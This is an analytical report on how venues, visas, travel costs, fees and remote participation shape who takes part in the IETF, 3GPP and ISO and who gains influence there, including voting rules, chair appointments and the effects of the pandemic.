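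Good evidence on employers' travel rules is scarce because companies rarely publish them. One remote participant in the Montreal survey gave "Travel ban by company" as the reason for staying at home, without naming the company or explaining the ban. Concern was greatest over Shenzhen, where the steering group's survey had predicted that half the usual onsite participants would stay away. Onsite attendance fell much less than that, but the IETF's revenue from the meeting was $1.33 million, 15% below budget. Employers' rules may have contributed to the shortfall, but the revenue figure does not distinguish their effect from that of visas, distance or a shortage of sponsors.

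In the experiment with remote rooms, participants gathered at a company's offices in Tokyo to follow the Shenzhen meeting, and the organisers later asked them what they would otherwise have done. IETF LLC's *Second Consultation on Remote Rooms for IETF Meetings* (2026) reports that 11% said they would have gone to Shenzhen. Most of the others would have joined online by themselves, and 22% would not have registered or attended at all. Shenzhen is a few hours' flight from Tokyo, so distance alone probably doesn't explain why so few would have travelled, but the consultation does not give people's reasons.

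A company's rules also affected who could use the Tokyo rooms. Somebody the organisers knew had to vouch for each guest to satisfy corporate security. The organisers took guests from only a few technical areas, partly to keep the number of responses manageable. Several people later said they would have liked an invitation.

Employers can tighten budgets without formally banning travel. After its Vancouver meeting, the IETF expected to go without a sponsored social event for at least a year because of corporate budget restrictions. Employers paid for 68% of onsite participants in Vancouver, down from 75% in the previous survey that asked about funding. The share who paid for themselves rose from 5% to 8%. With about 200 onsite responses, chance could account for some of these changes.

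### Fees and waivers

The early price of a week at the IETF's Shenzhen meeting was $925 onsite and $264 remotely. The Vienna prices were $950 and $270, but Austrian value-added tax raised the onsite price to $1,140. Companies can often reclaim that tax, but people who pay for themselves usually cannot.

IETF LLC's *LLC Board Minutes* (2025) propose an onsite fee for 2026 that rises from $950 for the earliest bookings to $1,180, and then to $1,300 in the last two weeks before a meeting. Someone whose employer approves the trip at the last minute would therefore pay 37% more than the earliest bookers. People who need visas have to pay before they can get a visa letter, and may then be unable to go. If they switch to remote participation, they get the difference back, but cancelling may cost them up to 10% of the fee.

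Even full-fee registrations do not cover the cost of IETF meetings. For 2026 the IETF budgeted $5.6 million in meeting expenses and $4.6 million in meeting revenue, so it has little room to lower fees without another source of money.

The IETF waives the fee for any remote participant who says they cannot afford it, with no limit on the number of waivers and no check on eligibility. Waivers for onsite participants are scarce.

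| Meeting | Remote fee waivers | Share of remote registrations | Onsite waivers requested from the IETF | Onsite waivers granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, July 2025 | 283 | 47% | 29 | 10 |
| Montreal, November 2025 | 413 | 52% | 23 | 10 |
| Shenzhen, March 2026 | 450 | 51% | 10 | 8 |
| Vienna, July 2026 | 397 | 59% | 26 | 14 |

The Madrid figures come from the *IETF Chair & IESG Report* (Danyliw, 2025), which also lists 1,098 onsite registrations there. The next two rows come from later plenary slides for Montreal (Danyliw, 2025) and Shenzhen (Danyliw, 2026), and the last comes from the IETF's slides for Vienna.

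Nobody checks eligibility for waivers, so the 59% who asked for one in Vienna may include people who could have paid. People who register for free also lose no money if they don't attend, which may explain part of the gap between the 672 remote registrations in Vienna and the 555 people who took part online. Remote waivers have become more common since 2024, when 258 remote participants used one at the Vancouver meeting, according to the DNS Research Federation.

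Across the four meetings in the table, the IETF received 88 requests for onsite fee waivers and granted 42, while applicants withdrew five. The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's sister body for research, granted 43 of its 51 requests, so academics had better odds. In Vienna the two bodies together waived fees for 24 of about 1,230 onsite participants. They waived $124,420 in remote fees, about nine times the $13,780 they waived in onsite fees.

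An onsite waiver does not cover the flight or the hotel. The IRTF also awards a few travel grants, four for Vienna and seven for Madrid, to early-career academics and doctoral students from under-represented groups who attend its research meetings, held alongside the IETF's. An independent engineer from Ghana who wants to work on routing protocols would not qualify and would have to look for an outside programme that brings newcomers to the IETF.

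3GPP members that join through ETSI, its European partner, pay according to how often their people attend. Under ETSI's 2025 scale, each delegate at each in-person meeting counts as one attendance. A company pays €900 a year for up to 3 attendances, €3,000 for 4 to 10, and €7,490 for 11 to 20. At the top of the scale, 901 to 1,000 attendances cost €221,700.

Large companies pay less per attendance. A small company that sends one engineer to six meetings of one working group pays €500 per attendance, while a company with 700 attendances pays about €156. The fee also jumps from one band to the next. If the small company sends a second engineer to the same six meetings, it moves up to 12 attendances and its bill rises from €3,000 to €7,490.

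In ISO, delegates from poorer countries often depend on their national body's budget or on a sponsor. France, for example, has paid for Moroccan delegates to the water committee.

### A year of meetings from three cities

The comparison below uses two cases to show how much a participant's home city affects the cost of taking part. In the first, one person attends all three of the IETF's 2026 meetings, in Shenzhen, Vienna and San Francisco. In the second, the only delegate of a small company that joined 3GPP through ETSI attends six meetings of one working group. The venues for the second case are those of the CT1 group's six meetings in the 2018 register: Montreal, Kunming, Osaka, Sophia Antipolis, West Palm Beach and Vilnius.

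The fees are the published early rates before tax, with San Francisco assumed to charge the same $950 as Vienna. The 3GPP fee is €3,000, converted at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. The other prices are round assumptions: $400 for a return flight within a continent, $1,200 for one between continents, and $1,500 for six nights' hotel and meals at any venue.

| Meetings and home city | Fees | Flights | Hotels and meals | Total |
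|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF, from San Francisco | $2,825 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $8,225 |
| IETF, from Berlin | $2,825 | $2,800 | $4,500 | $10,125 |
| IETF, from Nairobi | $2,825 | $3,600 | $4,500 | $10,925 |
| 3GPP, from San Francisco | $3,450 | $5,600 | $9,000 | $18,050 |
| 3GPP, from Berlin | $3,450 | $5,600 | $9,000 | $18,050 |
| 3GPP, from Nairobi | $3,450 | $7,200 | $9,000 | $19,650 |

On these assumptions, a delegate's home city affects cost less than the number of trips does. Delegates from San Francisco and Berlin pay the same to attend 3GPP, because each has two of the six meetings on their own continent. A delegate from Nairobi pays 9% more than either of them for 3GPP, and about a third more than the San Francisco delegate for the IETF.

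If flights from Nairobi cost twice as much as the table assumes, which is possible on routes with little competition, a year of IETF meetings would cost $14,525, or 77% more than from San Francisco, and a year of 3GPP meetings would cost $26,850, or 49% more. The table leaves out visa costs. A Kenyan engineer would need a visa for each of the IETF's three host countries in 2026, each with a fee and possibly a trip to an embassy.

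The gap is wider relative to income. The IETF total from Nairobi is roughly five times Kenya's annual income per person, while the total from San Francisco is about a tenth of the American figure. An employer in either city would also pay a salary for three weeks of meetings at the IETF, or six at 3GPP.

If the engineer in Nairobi won an onsite waiver for every IETF meeting, attending in person for the year would still cost $8,100, because fees are only about a quarter of the total. Joining all three meetings remotely costs $804 in fees, or nothing with remote waivers, which are available to almost anyone.

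### Which barrier stops whom

Removing one barrier helps only people who face no others. A Kenyan engineer who gets a visa still needs about $2,000 or more per meeting for the flight and hotel. An American whose employer pays for travel may not have to think about visas, but can still be kept away if the employer bans travel to the destination.

Engineers at large companies in rich countries have the fewest problems, because they rarely need visas and their employers pay. The venue matters to them mainly when their employer distrusts the host country and restricts travel there. Engineers at large Chinese companies also have employers who can pay, but some of them have repeatedly been left without visas for North American meetings. This has reduced Chinese attendance in North America, but China still supplied 9.8% of the participants in Vancouver, more than any country except the United States.

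People from countries under a US entry ban cannot get around it with money or an employer's help. Moving a meeting out of the United States removes that barrier for them if they can enter the new host country. Khademi, who lived in Norway, could attend a meeting in Vienna without leaving Europe's passport-free zone.

Cost is the first obstacle for academics in poor countries, freelancers and retired engineers. The venue matters less to them, unless it is close enough to avoid a long flight. In 2027 the IETF will meet in Kuala Lumpur, Berlin and Vancouver. Under the assumptions above, the engineer in Nairobi would again need three intercontinental flights and three hotel stays, at the same price as in 2026.

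## Does being in the room change the text of a standard?

A company that misses three consecutive face-to-face meetings of a 3GPP working group loses its vote in that group. The IETF and ISO attach fewer formal rights to attendance, and both let people who did not attend comment on decisions in writing. Being present may also help in less formal ways, such as by making it easier to become a chair, and researchers have studied some of these.

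### Earning and losing a vote at 3GPP

Under 3GPP (2026) procedures in force since January 2026, a member earns a vote in a group at the second face-to-face meeting it attends, unless it missed three in a row in between. It can also earn one by attending three consecutive meetings of any kind, including electronic ones. It loses the vote after missing three consecutive face-to-face meetings, or two consecutive meetings if at least one was electronic.

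A company can therefore keep its vote by sending somebody to every third face-to-face meeting. The 2018 register has six CT1 meetings, in Montreal, Kunming, Osaka, Sophia Antipolis, West Palm Beach and Vilnius. Under today's rules, a small company whose only engineer could not enter Canada or the United States would have missed two meetings, far apart, and kept its vote. If the engineer could enter only European countries, the company would have lost its vote in Osaka and regained it in Vilnius. The engineer could have attended the Sophia Antipolis meeting, but the company would have had no vote there.

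A company whose employee can't get a visa could hire a consultant who can enter the host country, because a member's representative need not be its employee. A member that already has a vote can also give it to another member as a proxy, and each member may carry up to five proxies. Both options are easier for a company that has money and allies.

A formal proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, so a few absences can decide a close vote. Suppose 56 members vote for a proposal and 24 against, so it fails with 70%. If one opponent is absent without a proxy, support rises to 70.9%, which is still too low. If two are absent, it rises to 71.8% and the proposal passes. Large companies are partly protected against this because a corporate group with many memberships may cast up to 16 votes. But 3GPP uses votes only as a fallback, so the right to object probably matters more than the right to vote.

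3GPP defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. At a face-to-face meeting, only people attending in person may object. An engineer following online can hear the group agree on a sentence that would hurt their company but has no formal way to stop it. The company can ask another member to speak for it. In exceptional cases it can ask the chair to introduce its documents, but the chair may refuse.

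3GPP gives opponents more time when someone has already objected openly. If a small minority holds out against a clear majority, the chair can declare a "working agreement", which lets the work continue. Any organisation can challenge the agreement by writing to the chair up to a week before the next suitable meeting, and the group must then vote. If fewer than 71% support the agreement, the group must reverse the changes made under it. A company that missed the original discussion can use this procedure only if someone else kept up the opposition at the meeting.

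### What the pandemic changed

When 3GPP stopped meeting in person in 2020, its members had no way to earn votes, because only face-to-face attendance counted. A later face-to-face meeting also had to ratify any decision made at an electronic one. Stephen Hayes, who chaired the group that maintains the procedures, wrote in 3GPP's newsletter (*Procedures for the New Age*) that members had shown commitment by sending a delegate, and that commitment was "harder to quantify" online.

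In November 2021, 3GPP's *Voting Rights* (2021) collected members' views on a replacement. Huawei suggested that members earn a vote by attending perhaps six electronic meetings in a row and lose it after one absence. Nokia also thought online presence should count for less. Deutsche Telekom wanted every member to have a vote in every group, but Samsung feared that companies would then be less willing to compromise because they could try to force a vote instead. Novamint argued that tying rights to attendance would "only favour more and more big companies", which can afford to attend every meeting.

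Vodafone thought the number of meetings needed to gain or lose a vote should be reconsidered, since nobody should have to miss an electronic meeting for lack of a visa. This implies that the old allowance of three missed meetings partly accommodated people who could not travel. The rules 3GPP adopted fit that reasoning, because members now lose their votes sooner when they miss electronic meetings. The record does not show whether Vodafone's comment influenced the rules.

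The new rules applied from March 2022. According to Hayes, 3GPP also paused formal votes for each group's first two meetings so that companies unable to earn a vote during the pandemic could earn one.

3GPP also created a hardship exemption, under which a missed meeting does not count against a member. Under the current procedures, it applies only when 3GPP's coordination group activates a special annex for restricted travel. It then covers all members that joined through one regional partner, for one meeting, so it would not help a single company whose engineer's visa came too late.

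### Attendance rules at the IETF and ISO

The IETF does not vote on standards, but until recently it reserved one right for people who travelled to its meetings, which was volunteering for its nominating committee. The committee's ten voting members are chosen at random from the volunteers. To volunteer, a person had to have attended three of the last five meetings, in practice in person. According to *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023), attendance was a reasonable sign of commitment for many years, but the requirement always excluded some people.

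The IETF began to relax this rule after six consecutive online meetings in 2020 and 2021 had left it with nobody who would qualify. There are now three ways to become eligible, and a volunteer needs only one:

- attending three of the last five meetings, where logging in to one online session counts as attending a meeting;
- having served as a working group chair or secretary in the last three years;
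- having been a listed author or editor of at least two published IETF documents in the last five years.

The five meetings up to the end of 2026 took place in Madrid, Montreal, Shenzhen, Vienna and San Francisco. Under the old rule, an engineer who skipped Shenzhen and San Francisco would still have qualified by attending the other three, but not if they also failed to get a Canadian visa. Under the current rule, they can qualify from home in either case.

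In exchange, the IETF accepted a risk that a company could pack the committee. Duke pointed out that this used to require paying for three trips per volunteer and now takes only three logins over at least eight months. Even so, with 300 genuine volunteers and no limit on seats per organisation, an attacker would need 365 volunteers of its own for an even chance of filling six of the ten seats. The actual limit is two seats per organisation, so three organisations working together would need 771 volunteers.

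Losing a place in this pool would have had little effect on any particular text. With 300 volunteers, each has a one in 30 chance of serving on the committee, which selects area directors. The area directors appoint the working group chairs, and the chairs judge whether their group agrees on its draft.

In ISO, the obligations apply to countries. The joint rules of ISO and the IEC require P-members to contribute to meetings as well as vote (ISO/IEC, 2026). A P-member counts as persistently inactive if it misses two successive committee meetings and has no expert appointed to the technical work. Attending remotely or appointing one expert is enough to avoid this status. A country that stays inactive after a reminder becomes an observer and can ask to become a P-member again after 12 months.

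A country could therefore keep its P-member status without sending anybody abroad. It would lose that status sooner by not voting, because the secretariat has to report a P-member that misses even one of the main ballots. Many poorer countries already seem to participate in this limited way, judging by the proportion that join committees without sending delegates to the plenaries.

### Written checks on the people in the room

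The IETF requires meeting decisions to go back to the mailing list, which gives an absent engineer a second chance to object. Its draft rewrite of the working group rules also treats online contribution and attendance as equally valid forms of participation. A chair cannot decide only by counting heads in the room. A July 2026 draft on decision-making from the IETF (2026) repeats the long-standing guidance that 51% of a group is not rough consensus, and that neither volume nor persistence shows which view is dominant.

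The chair still has to decide which view is dominant. An objection on the mailing list arrives after the people in the room have heard the arguments and reached a compromise, and its writer cannot see who might be persuaded. A chair may reasonably be reluctant to reopen a question that 50 people have just settled, although no rule disadvantages later objections.

ISO's check is more formal. After the experts finish a draft, every national body may vote on it, whether or not it has joined the committee. ISO/IEC set out the steps:

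1. The committee draft goes to members for comments, normally for eight weeks.
2. The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
3. If the text needs technical changes, a final draft usually follows, with a six-week vote under the same thresholds.

Countries can cast these votes without sending anyone to a meeting. But the comments submitted with the votes go to a meeting, where the working group that wrote the draft typically decides how to respond. The committee must answer every comment but does not have to accept it. At the final ballot, a country can only approve or reject the text, because the rules forbid technical changes by then.

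Meetings also affect how ISO judges consensus before the enquiry vote. Its rules define sustained opposition as views expressed at minuted meetings and maintained by an important part of the interests concerned. On a strict reading, a national body that objects only in writing has not shown sustained opposition, although the committee must still reply. The ballot therefore protects countries from a standard that many of them dislike, but it does less for a single country that wants to change a sentence.

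3GPP also allows votes by correspondence, which last 30 days and need no quorum. Its procedures recommend voting at face-to-face meetings instead, because that encourages members to look for consensus first.

### Who becomes a chair

A chair can affect a text more than an ordinary participant. Chairs run the discussion, decide whether to accept technical contributions, and judge whether a group has reached consensus or needs to vote. Companies have gone to court over how chairs used this power. In a 1982 case brought by Hydrolevel, the US Supreme Court held an American engineering society liable under antitrust law for the conduct of people in its committees. TruePosition later sued Ericsson and others over a decision in 3GPP, although 3GPP's governing bodies had found that the chair followed the rules.

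In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people. The 3GPP records came from 2,720 working group and plenary meetings between 1999 and early 2019, and the IETF records from 75 general meetings between 1994 and 2019. Intel and Qualcomm, which both appear in the data, helped to fund Baron's research centre.

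The chairs had far more experience than other attendees. Between 2014 and 2017, the average 3GPP chair had attended 113 meetings, compared with 57 for all attendees. At the IETF, the averages were 33 for chairs and 11 for all attendees. IETF chairs had each written about 12 published documents and sent more than 600 mailing list messages, five or six times as many as the average attendee.

To find out which of these differences mattered, Baron and Kanevskaia compared each person newly appointed to an existing group, 110 at 3GPP and 585 at the IETF, with everyone else who had attended in the previous year. Attendance in that year strongly predicted appointment in both bodies. At 3GPP, each additional working group meeting a person had attended multiplied the odds of appointment by about 1.8. At the IETF, which holds only three main meetings a year, each one multiplied the odds by about three.

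These effects are large for anyone whose attendance depends on a visa. If they were causal, an IETF participant who missed one of the three meetings would have a third of the odds of an otherwise similar participant who attended all three. By the same estimates, one more IETF meeting improved the odds about as much as 800 more messages to the working group's mailing list.

But attendance is not necessarily the cause, since attending regularly may partly be a sign that a person was already a plausible candidate. People who hope to chair a group go to its meetings, and an area director looking for a chair will probably tell a likely candidate to come. The IETF comparison also included everyone who attended a general meeting, most of whom had nothing to do with the group in question.

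Experienced participants from some regions gained office more often than those from others. Baron and Kanevskaia also reported where attendees and chairs lived between 2014 and 2017.

| Region | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
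| North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| Rest of the world | 7% | 5% | 19% | 4% |

People from outside North America and Europe made up 37% of IETF attendees and 9% of chairs, so attending was not enough to make them chairs in proportion to their numbers. Some of the gap may reflect how recently they joined, since the average IETF chair had first attended about 14 years earlier. Language and missed meetings may also contribute. The comparison of candidates left out region, so it cannot show how much of the gap would remain between people with equal experience.

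Employees of Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, the five companies with the most attendance, held far more chair positions at both 3GPP and the IETF than their share of attendees would suggest. At 3GPP, the individuals' experience and other characteristics of their companies accounted for the difference. At the IETF, an advantage remained after accounting for these factors, even though participants formally take part as individuals.

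Baron and Kanevskaia tested this further by following people who changed employers. An engineer's talent stays much the same after a move, so a change in the chance of becoming a chair is more likely to come from the employer. But a company might hire someone because that person is about to become a chair, so they also looked at engineers who had not chosen to move, whose employer had merged with another company or split from one. For the 289 such engineers at the IETF, joining one of the five big companies appeared to raise the chance of appointment, but the result just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The effect at the IETF was clearer across all changes of employer. They found no consistent gain at 3GPP.

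Baron and Kanevskaia attribute this to 3GPP's rules, which deliberately balance its leaders. Its chairs and vice-chairs should not come from the same region or corporate group unless nobody else is available, while the IETF has no such requirement. This supports the view that employers matter more than places, at least at the IETF. Baron and Kanevskaia left to future research the question of what chairs do to a text once they have the job.

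### Gaining from meetings without changing the text

Some benefits of attendance are unrelated to the wording of a standard. *Scanning the Commons?* (Waguespack and Fleming, 2009) studied venture-funded start-ups in networking and data communications and found that those that took part in the IETF were more likely to be bought or go public. It compared four possible reasons: the IETF endorsed the start-up's technology, the start-up developed its technology openly there (with or without endorsement), its staff attended meetings, or they held leadership positions.

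*Scanning the Commons?* reports that attendance had the strongest effect, followed by leadership positions among start-ups that attended often. Endorsement of a start-up's own technology had no statistically significant effect. If that is right, the start-ups benefited mainly from what they learned and whom they met. An engineer who cannot get a visa could then lose those benefits even if the standard came out the same.

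A related study, *Private Benefit from Public Good*, compared American information technology start-ups that took part in the IETF with those that did not. It found that start-ups that participated in any way, even just by monitoring the work, generally had a shorter wait before a sale or share offering, except those with strong protection for their intellectual property.

Neither result proves that the meetings made the start-ups successful. A start-up with a promising product and generous investors can afford to send engineers to three countries a year, and is also more likely to find a buyer.

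### Strong companies both attend and win

The same objection applies to any study that compares proposals by whether their authors attended, because companies tend to send people when they have a good proposal to defend.

Comparing adoption rates for proposals with and without their authors in the room can mislead. Suppose a working group receives 100 strong proposals and 100 weak ones, and adopts 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, whoever is in the room. Authors attend for 90 of the strong proposals but only 30 of the weak ones. The group then adopts 50% of the proposals whose authors attend and 25% of the rest, even though attendance has no effect on its decisions.

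| | Strong proposals | Weak proposals | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author attended | 90 | 30 | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Author stayed away | 10 | 70 | 20 of 80 | 25% |

In this example, proposals with an author in the room succeed twice as often, even though attendance has no effect. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that a visa refusal halves a proposal's chances.

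A simple comparison can also be biased the other way, making attendance look less useful than it is, if difficult proposals attract more of it. An uncontroversial correction passes without anybody there to defend it, while a company may fly in three engineers to defend a proposal that its rivals dislike.

Statistical controls can adjust only for what has been recorded. Baron and Kanevskaia could count a person's meetings, publications and patents, but nobody has a similar measure of a proposal's quality. Their use of mergers is a better model, because a merger changes an engineer's employer for reasons unrelated to the engineer. A study of attendance needs a similar outside change that affects who comes to a meeting but not the quality of their proposals.

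### Using the venue as a natural experiment

Meeting locations might help show whether attendance affects a standard's text, because standards bodies book many of them years ahead and attendance from the host region usually rises. If the quality of a company's proposals stays about the same from year to year, any difference in their success between nearby and distant meetings could come from the difference in attendance.

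No published study appears to link the venue of a meeting to the content of a standard. The studies of chairs and start-ups did not use the venue at all. Such a study would compare proposals from the same region at nearby and distant venues, and estimate the effect as follows:

effect of attending = (adoption rate nearby − adoption rate far away) ÷ (attendance rate nearby − attendance rate far away)

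Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers from one region submit 400 proposals to nearby meetings and 400 to distant ones. At the nearby meetings, 80% of the proposals have an author in the room and the groups adopt 36% of them. At the distant meetings, 50% have an author in the room and the groups adopt 30%. Then:

(36% − 30%) ÷ (80% − 50%) = 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2

For every 100 proposals, 30 more authors attended when the meeting was nearby rather than distant, and the groups adopted six more proposals. An author's attendance therefore raised a proposal's chance of adoption by 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to proposals whose authors would come to a nearby meeting but not a distant one, so it does not show how attendance affects proposals from a large equipment maker that attends everywhere.

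With these numbers, even 800 proposals would give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 42 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. A study would need about 960 proposals at each kind of venue to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or about 8,400 if the venue changed attendance by only 10 points instead of 30. Most regions and working groups are too small for this, so researchers would have to combine many groups over many years.

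3GPP is probably the best place for such a study, since Baron and Gupta's database already covers both attendance and the documents companies submitted. But the big equipment makers attend wherever a group meets, so the study would have to focus on occasional visitors such as KDDI and SoftBank, which probably submit fewer proposals.

The estimate could also be wrong if companies hold back important proposals until the group meets nearby. Proposals at nearby meetings would then be better than those at distant ones, and researchers would mistake that difference for an effect of attendance. They could partly avoid this by looking at proposals that were already under discussion when the body chose the venue, though many proposals do not last until the meeting.

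A national industry may also volunteer to host a working group because it is about to push for its own variant of a technology. Its proposals might then have done well that year wherever the group met. A rotation set years in advance therefore gives safer evidence that location matters than an invitation accepted a few months before the meeting.

A meeting's location affects whether a proposal's critics attend, as well as whether its author does. When a meeting moves to Asia, some Europeans and Americans stay away, including some who would have objected. An Asian proposal might then pass because its critics were missing, even if its author would have attended anyway. The formula would count this as a benefit of the author's presence. To separate the effect of the author's presence from that of the critics' absence, a study would need to record who opposed each proposal and where they were.

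Timing is also a problem for researchers, because a text usually passes through several meetings. A group may discuss a proposal in Montreal, argue about it by email and adopt it in Osaka. Researchers would need to decide in advance which meeting counts, such as the first one where the group discussed the proposal, and then track the proposal for a year or more.

Adoption is also a crude measure of influence. A group might adopt a company's minor correction and reject its one important request. Someone who keeps a harmful sentence out of a standard may have more effect than someone who gets five harmless ones accepted, but the number of adopted proposals would not show it. Rob Shakir's objection in Bangkok, for example, would appear only as a delay to somebody else's document. A careful study would compare the wording of drafts before and after each meeting and note whose objections led to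 the changes.

Visa delays, like those that affected at least 50 people before the IETF's 2024 Vancouver meeting, offer a cleaner but much smaller experiment. Whether a visa arrives before or after a meeting probably has little to do with the quality of the applicant's draft. Researchers could compare the drafts of delayed applicants with those of applicants from the same countries whose visas arrived in time. The IETF would have to share the names in confidence, and many of the 50 may have had no draft under discussion. A single meeting would yield far too few cases, so the IETF would need to keep the same records for many years and in several host countries.

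## Can remote participation replace travel?

During the pandemic, the IETF held six consecutive meetings online, from March 2020 to November 2021, and 3GPP met only online from early 2020 until June 2022. Nobody needed a visa or a flight to take part. If the host country affects which regions turn up, each region's share of attendance should have stopped fluctuating in those years. The work should also have slowed down if delegates have to meet in person to settle difficult questions.

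### The IETF without a venue

In March 2020 the IETF had less than two weeks to move its Vancouver meeting online. It held about four hours of sessions a day, with no more than two at once, and left the other working groups to meet online over the next six weeks. BTW Media put attendance at 701. The July and November meetings had nearly full programmes, with days of five to six hours, and attendance rose to 1,120 and then 1,279.

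| Meeting | Format | Annual report | Survey report |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Online | 1,329 | 1,196 |
| July 2021 | Online | 1,411 | 1,329 |
| November 2021 | Online | 1,347 | 1,175 |
| Vienna, 2022 | Hybrid | | 1,273 |

The higher figures are registrations from the IETF's annual report for 2021. The lower ones come from the survey report that the IETF (2022) published after its first hybrid meeting, and probably leave out no-shows. On those figures, the hybrid meeting in Vienna drew 3% more people than the average online meeting of 2021. This is weak support for Daley's claim that fully online meetings did not attract the most people, because most of the Vienna participants were also remote.

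Kühlewind and Duke reported in the IETF's *Guidelines for the Organization of Fully Online Meetings* that the mix of countries at online meetings stayed stable through 2021, even though the meetings followed the working hours of a different city each time. They contrasted this with in-person meetings, where attendance often fluctuates with location. They published no country figures, but their account fits the host-region effect in the attendance lists, since the swings largely disappeared when no country was the host.

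The regional mix of participants can be stable and still narrow. In May 2021, after a year without travel, the IETF surveyed everyone on its mailing lists. About 78% of respondents were from North America or Europe, 12% from Asia and 1.5% from Africa. After the hybrid Montreal meeting in 2025, 80% of survey respondents lived in North America or Europe and 1.7% in Africa (IETF). The two surveys reached different groups, and many subscribers had joined the lists long before the pandemic. But removing the need for flights and visas does not seem to have brought in many Africans within a year, so other obstacles must matter too.

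Remote participation still depends partly on employers, because an online meeting saves them the air fare but takes a week of an employee's work. In 2020 the IETF wrote to about 5,250 addresses of people who had registered for a meeting in 2018 or 2019 but not for the online meeting in July 2020. According to BTW Media, 113 respondents explained why they had stopped participating in the IETF altogether, with 35% saying their employer no longer supported it and 32% saying they could not spare the time.

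Participants in the IETF's November 2021 meeting liked the formal sessions better than the informal parts, rating the meeting's structure 4.23 out of five, side meetings 3.46, and opportunities for social interaction 2.79 (IETF). Kühlewind and Duke wrote that the IETF had invested significantly in online tools for corridor conversations, but that many people never used them because they did not know about them, disliked them, or preferred to eat or sleep.

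### Did the IETF get less done?

Daley's statement that productivity was "notably down" when the IETF met only online rests on work by the steering group, which does not appear to have published it. Kühlewind and Duke found, more narrowly, that fewer new drafts arrived in 2020 and 2021, while total submissions, including revisions, stayed about the same. They thought the loss of informal conversations might explain the drop in new drafts, since people often get ideas for new work by talking to each other.

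The IETF's proceedings list the new drafts submitted between consecutive meetings and how many of them arrived in the final four weeks. The first two rows come from the proceedings of the July and November 2021 meetings (IETF (2021); IETF (2021)), and the last row comes from the Shenzhen proceedings (IETF).

| Meeting | Weeks since previous meeting | New drafts | New drafts per week | Share in final four weeks | Share if spread evenly |
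|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021, online | 20 | 375 | 19 | 32% | 20% |
| November 2021, online | 15 | 281 | 19 | 54% | 27% |
| Shenzhen, March 2026, hybrid | 19 | 733 | 39 | 34% | 21% |

People submitted new drafts twice as fast before the Shenzhen meeting as in 2021, but in-person meetings may explain little of the increase. The IETF has grown and taken up new subjects, and AI tools have made drafts quicker to write. A fair test would compare 2021 with 2019.

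The last two columns are more informative. Authors tend to finish drafts just before a meeting, and they did so at least as much before the online meetings as before Shenzhen, so the online meetings still worked as deadlines. If the IETF lost something by meeting online, it was probably the conversations that start new work.

The pandemic itself could also have reduced the number of new drafts, even if online meetings had been as good as in-person ones. Schools closed, people fell ill and employers cut budgets. Some respondents to the IETF's July 2020 survey wrote that they used the breaks between sessions to feed their children.

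Online interim meetings remained common after the pandemic. Working groups held more than 250 in 2021, over twice as many as in 2019, and 258 in 2025. Kühlewind and Duke found interim meetings good for detailed work among a group's most active members, but less likely to attract people with a casual interest. Groups tended to hold them at hours that suited most participants, which could exclude the rest. In the IETF (2020) survey about online meetings, one respondent complained that interim meetings were replacing discussion on the mailing lists and narrowing the range of people who reviewed each draft. More of the work may now take place in meetings that require no travel but that fewer people follow.

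### 3GPP by email

3GPP studied remote participation before it had to rely on it. *Virtual Meetings and Virtual Attendance* (2017) compared twelve ways of helping delegates who could not come, including those without visas. It recommended only two: letting a parent body vote for a group that seldom met, and letting a chair introduce an absent company's documents as a last resort. It raised the concern that remote delegates might miss side conversations and, away from their peers, become less willing to compromise. It also predicted that email discussions of controversial topics would converge slowly, and that online meetings were unlikely to produce useful results unless the agenda was drastically cut.

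*Planning the Great Comeback*, by Morand, Chen and Mayer, the chairs of 3GPP's three plenary groups, describes how working groups met by email and conference call from early 2020. Calls usually lasted under three hours so that as few delegates as possible had to join in the middle of the night. Email suited every time zone but was slow, especially for arguments about equations or graphs. Working group meetings that used to take a week took longer, and delegates' workload rose.

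Diana Pani, who worked on 5G standards at the wireless company InterDigital, described one such meeting in a blog post. Fierce Network's *5G standards groups tweak process amid COVID-19 outbreak* reported that the meeting stretched from one week to two and needed hundreds of email discussions. Delegates did not use video because earlier attempts to connect people around the world had often failed. Pani thought it was "a lot easier to say no" to someone you could not see. At in-person meetings, up to 15 people would gather during coffee breaks to argue a point through faster than they could in the main room.

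Michael Thelander of Signals Research Group, an analyst firm, went further and called agreement on controversial items by email "virtually impossible". But his firm also said that delegates working by email gave way more readily on uncontroversial items and made fewer frivolous comments, because writing an email takes more effort than picking up a microphone.

*March 16-20, 2020 3GPP “E-Plenary” Meetings Recap* (Prochaska, 2020), written for FirstNet, the American public-safety network, describes several items that stalled at the online plenaries. FirstNet wanted 5G phones to keep a call going when a user lost the signal and had to connect through somebody else's phone. After a long online discussion, the plenary could not decide whether this was part of the next release and sent the question back to a working group. Manufacturers and operators also failed to agree on standard sets of phone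 features. In a third case, Prochaska thought the plenary might need a vote to choose a protocol.

Companies disagree in person too, so these cases do not show that email was the cause. 3GPP's rules may also have made things worse. According to TelecomTV's *e-meetings provoke update to working procedures* (2020), 3GPP did not approve emergency procedures for voting at e-meetings until May, so in March it had no normal way to break a deadlock.

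The delays to 3GPP's specifications, which it publishes in numbered releases, were short. 3GPP moved the deadline for the detailed protocols of Release 16 from March to June 2020, but kept the June deadline for the final message formats. It postponed Release 17 by three months, to September 2021. By May 2022, Release 17 was finished, and Toufik, who directs the team that supports 3GPP's meetings, noted in *June Plenaries Go F2F* that delegates had done all the work during the pandemic.

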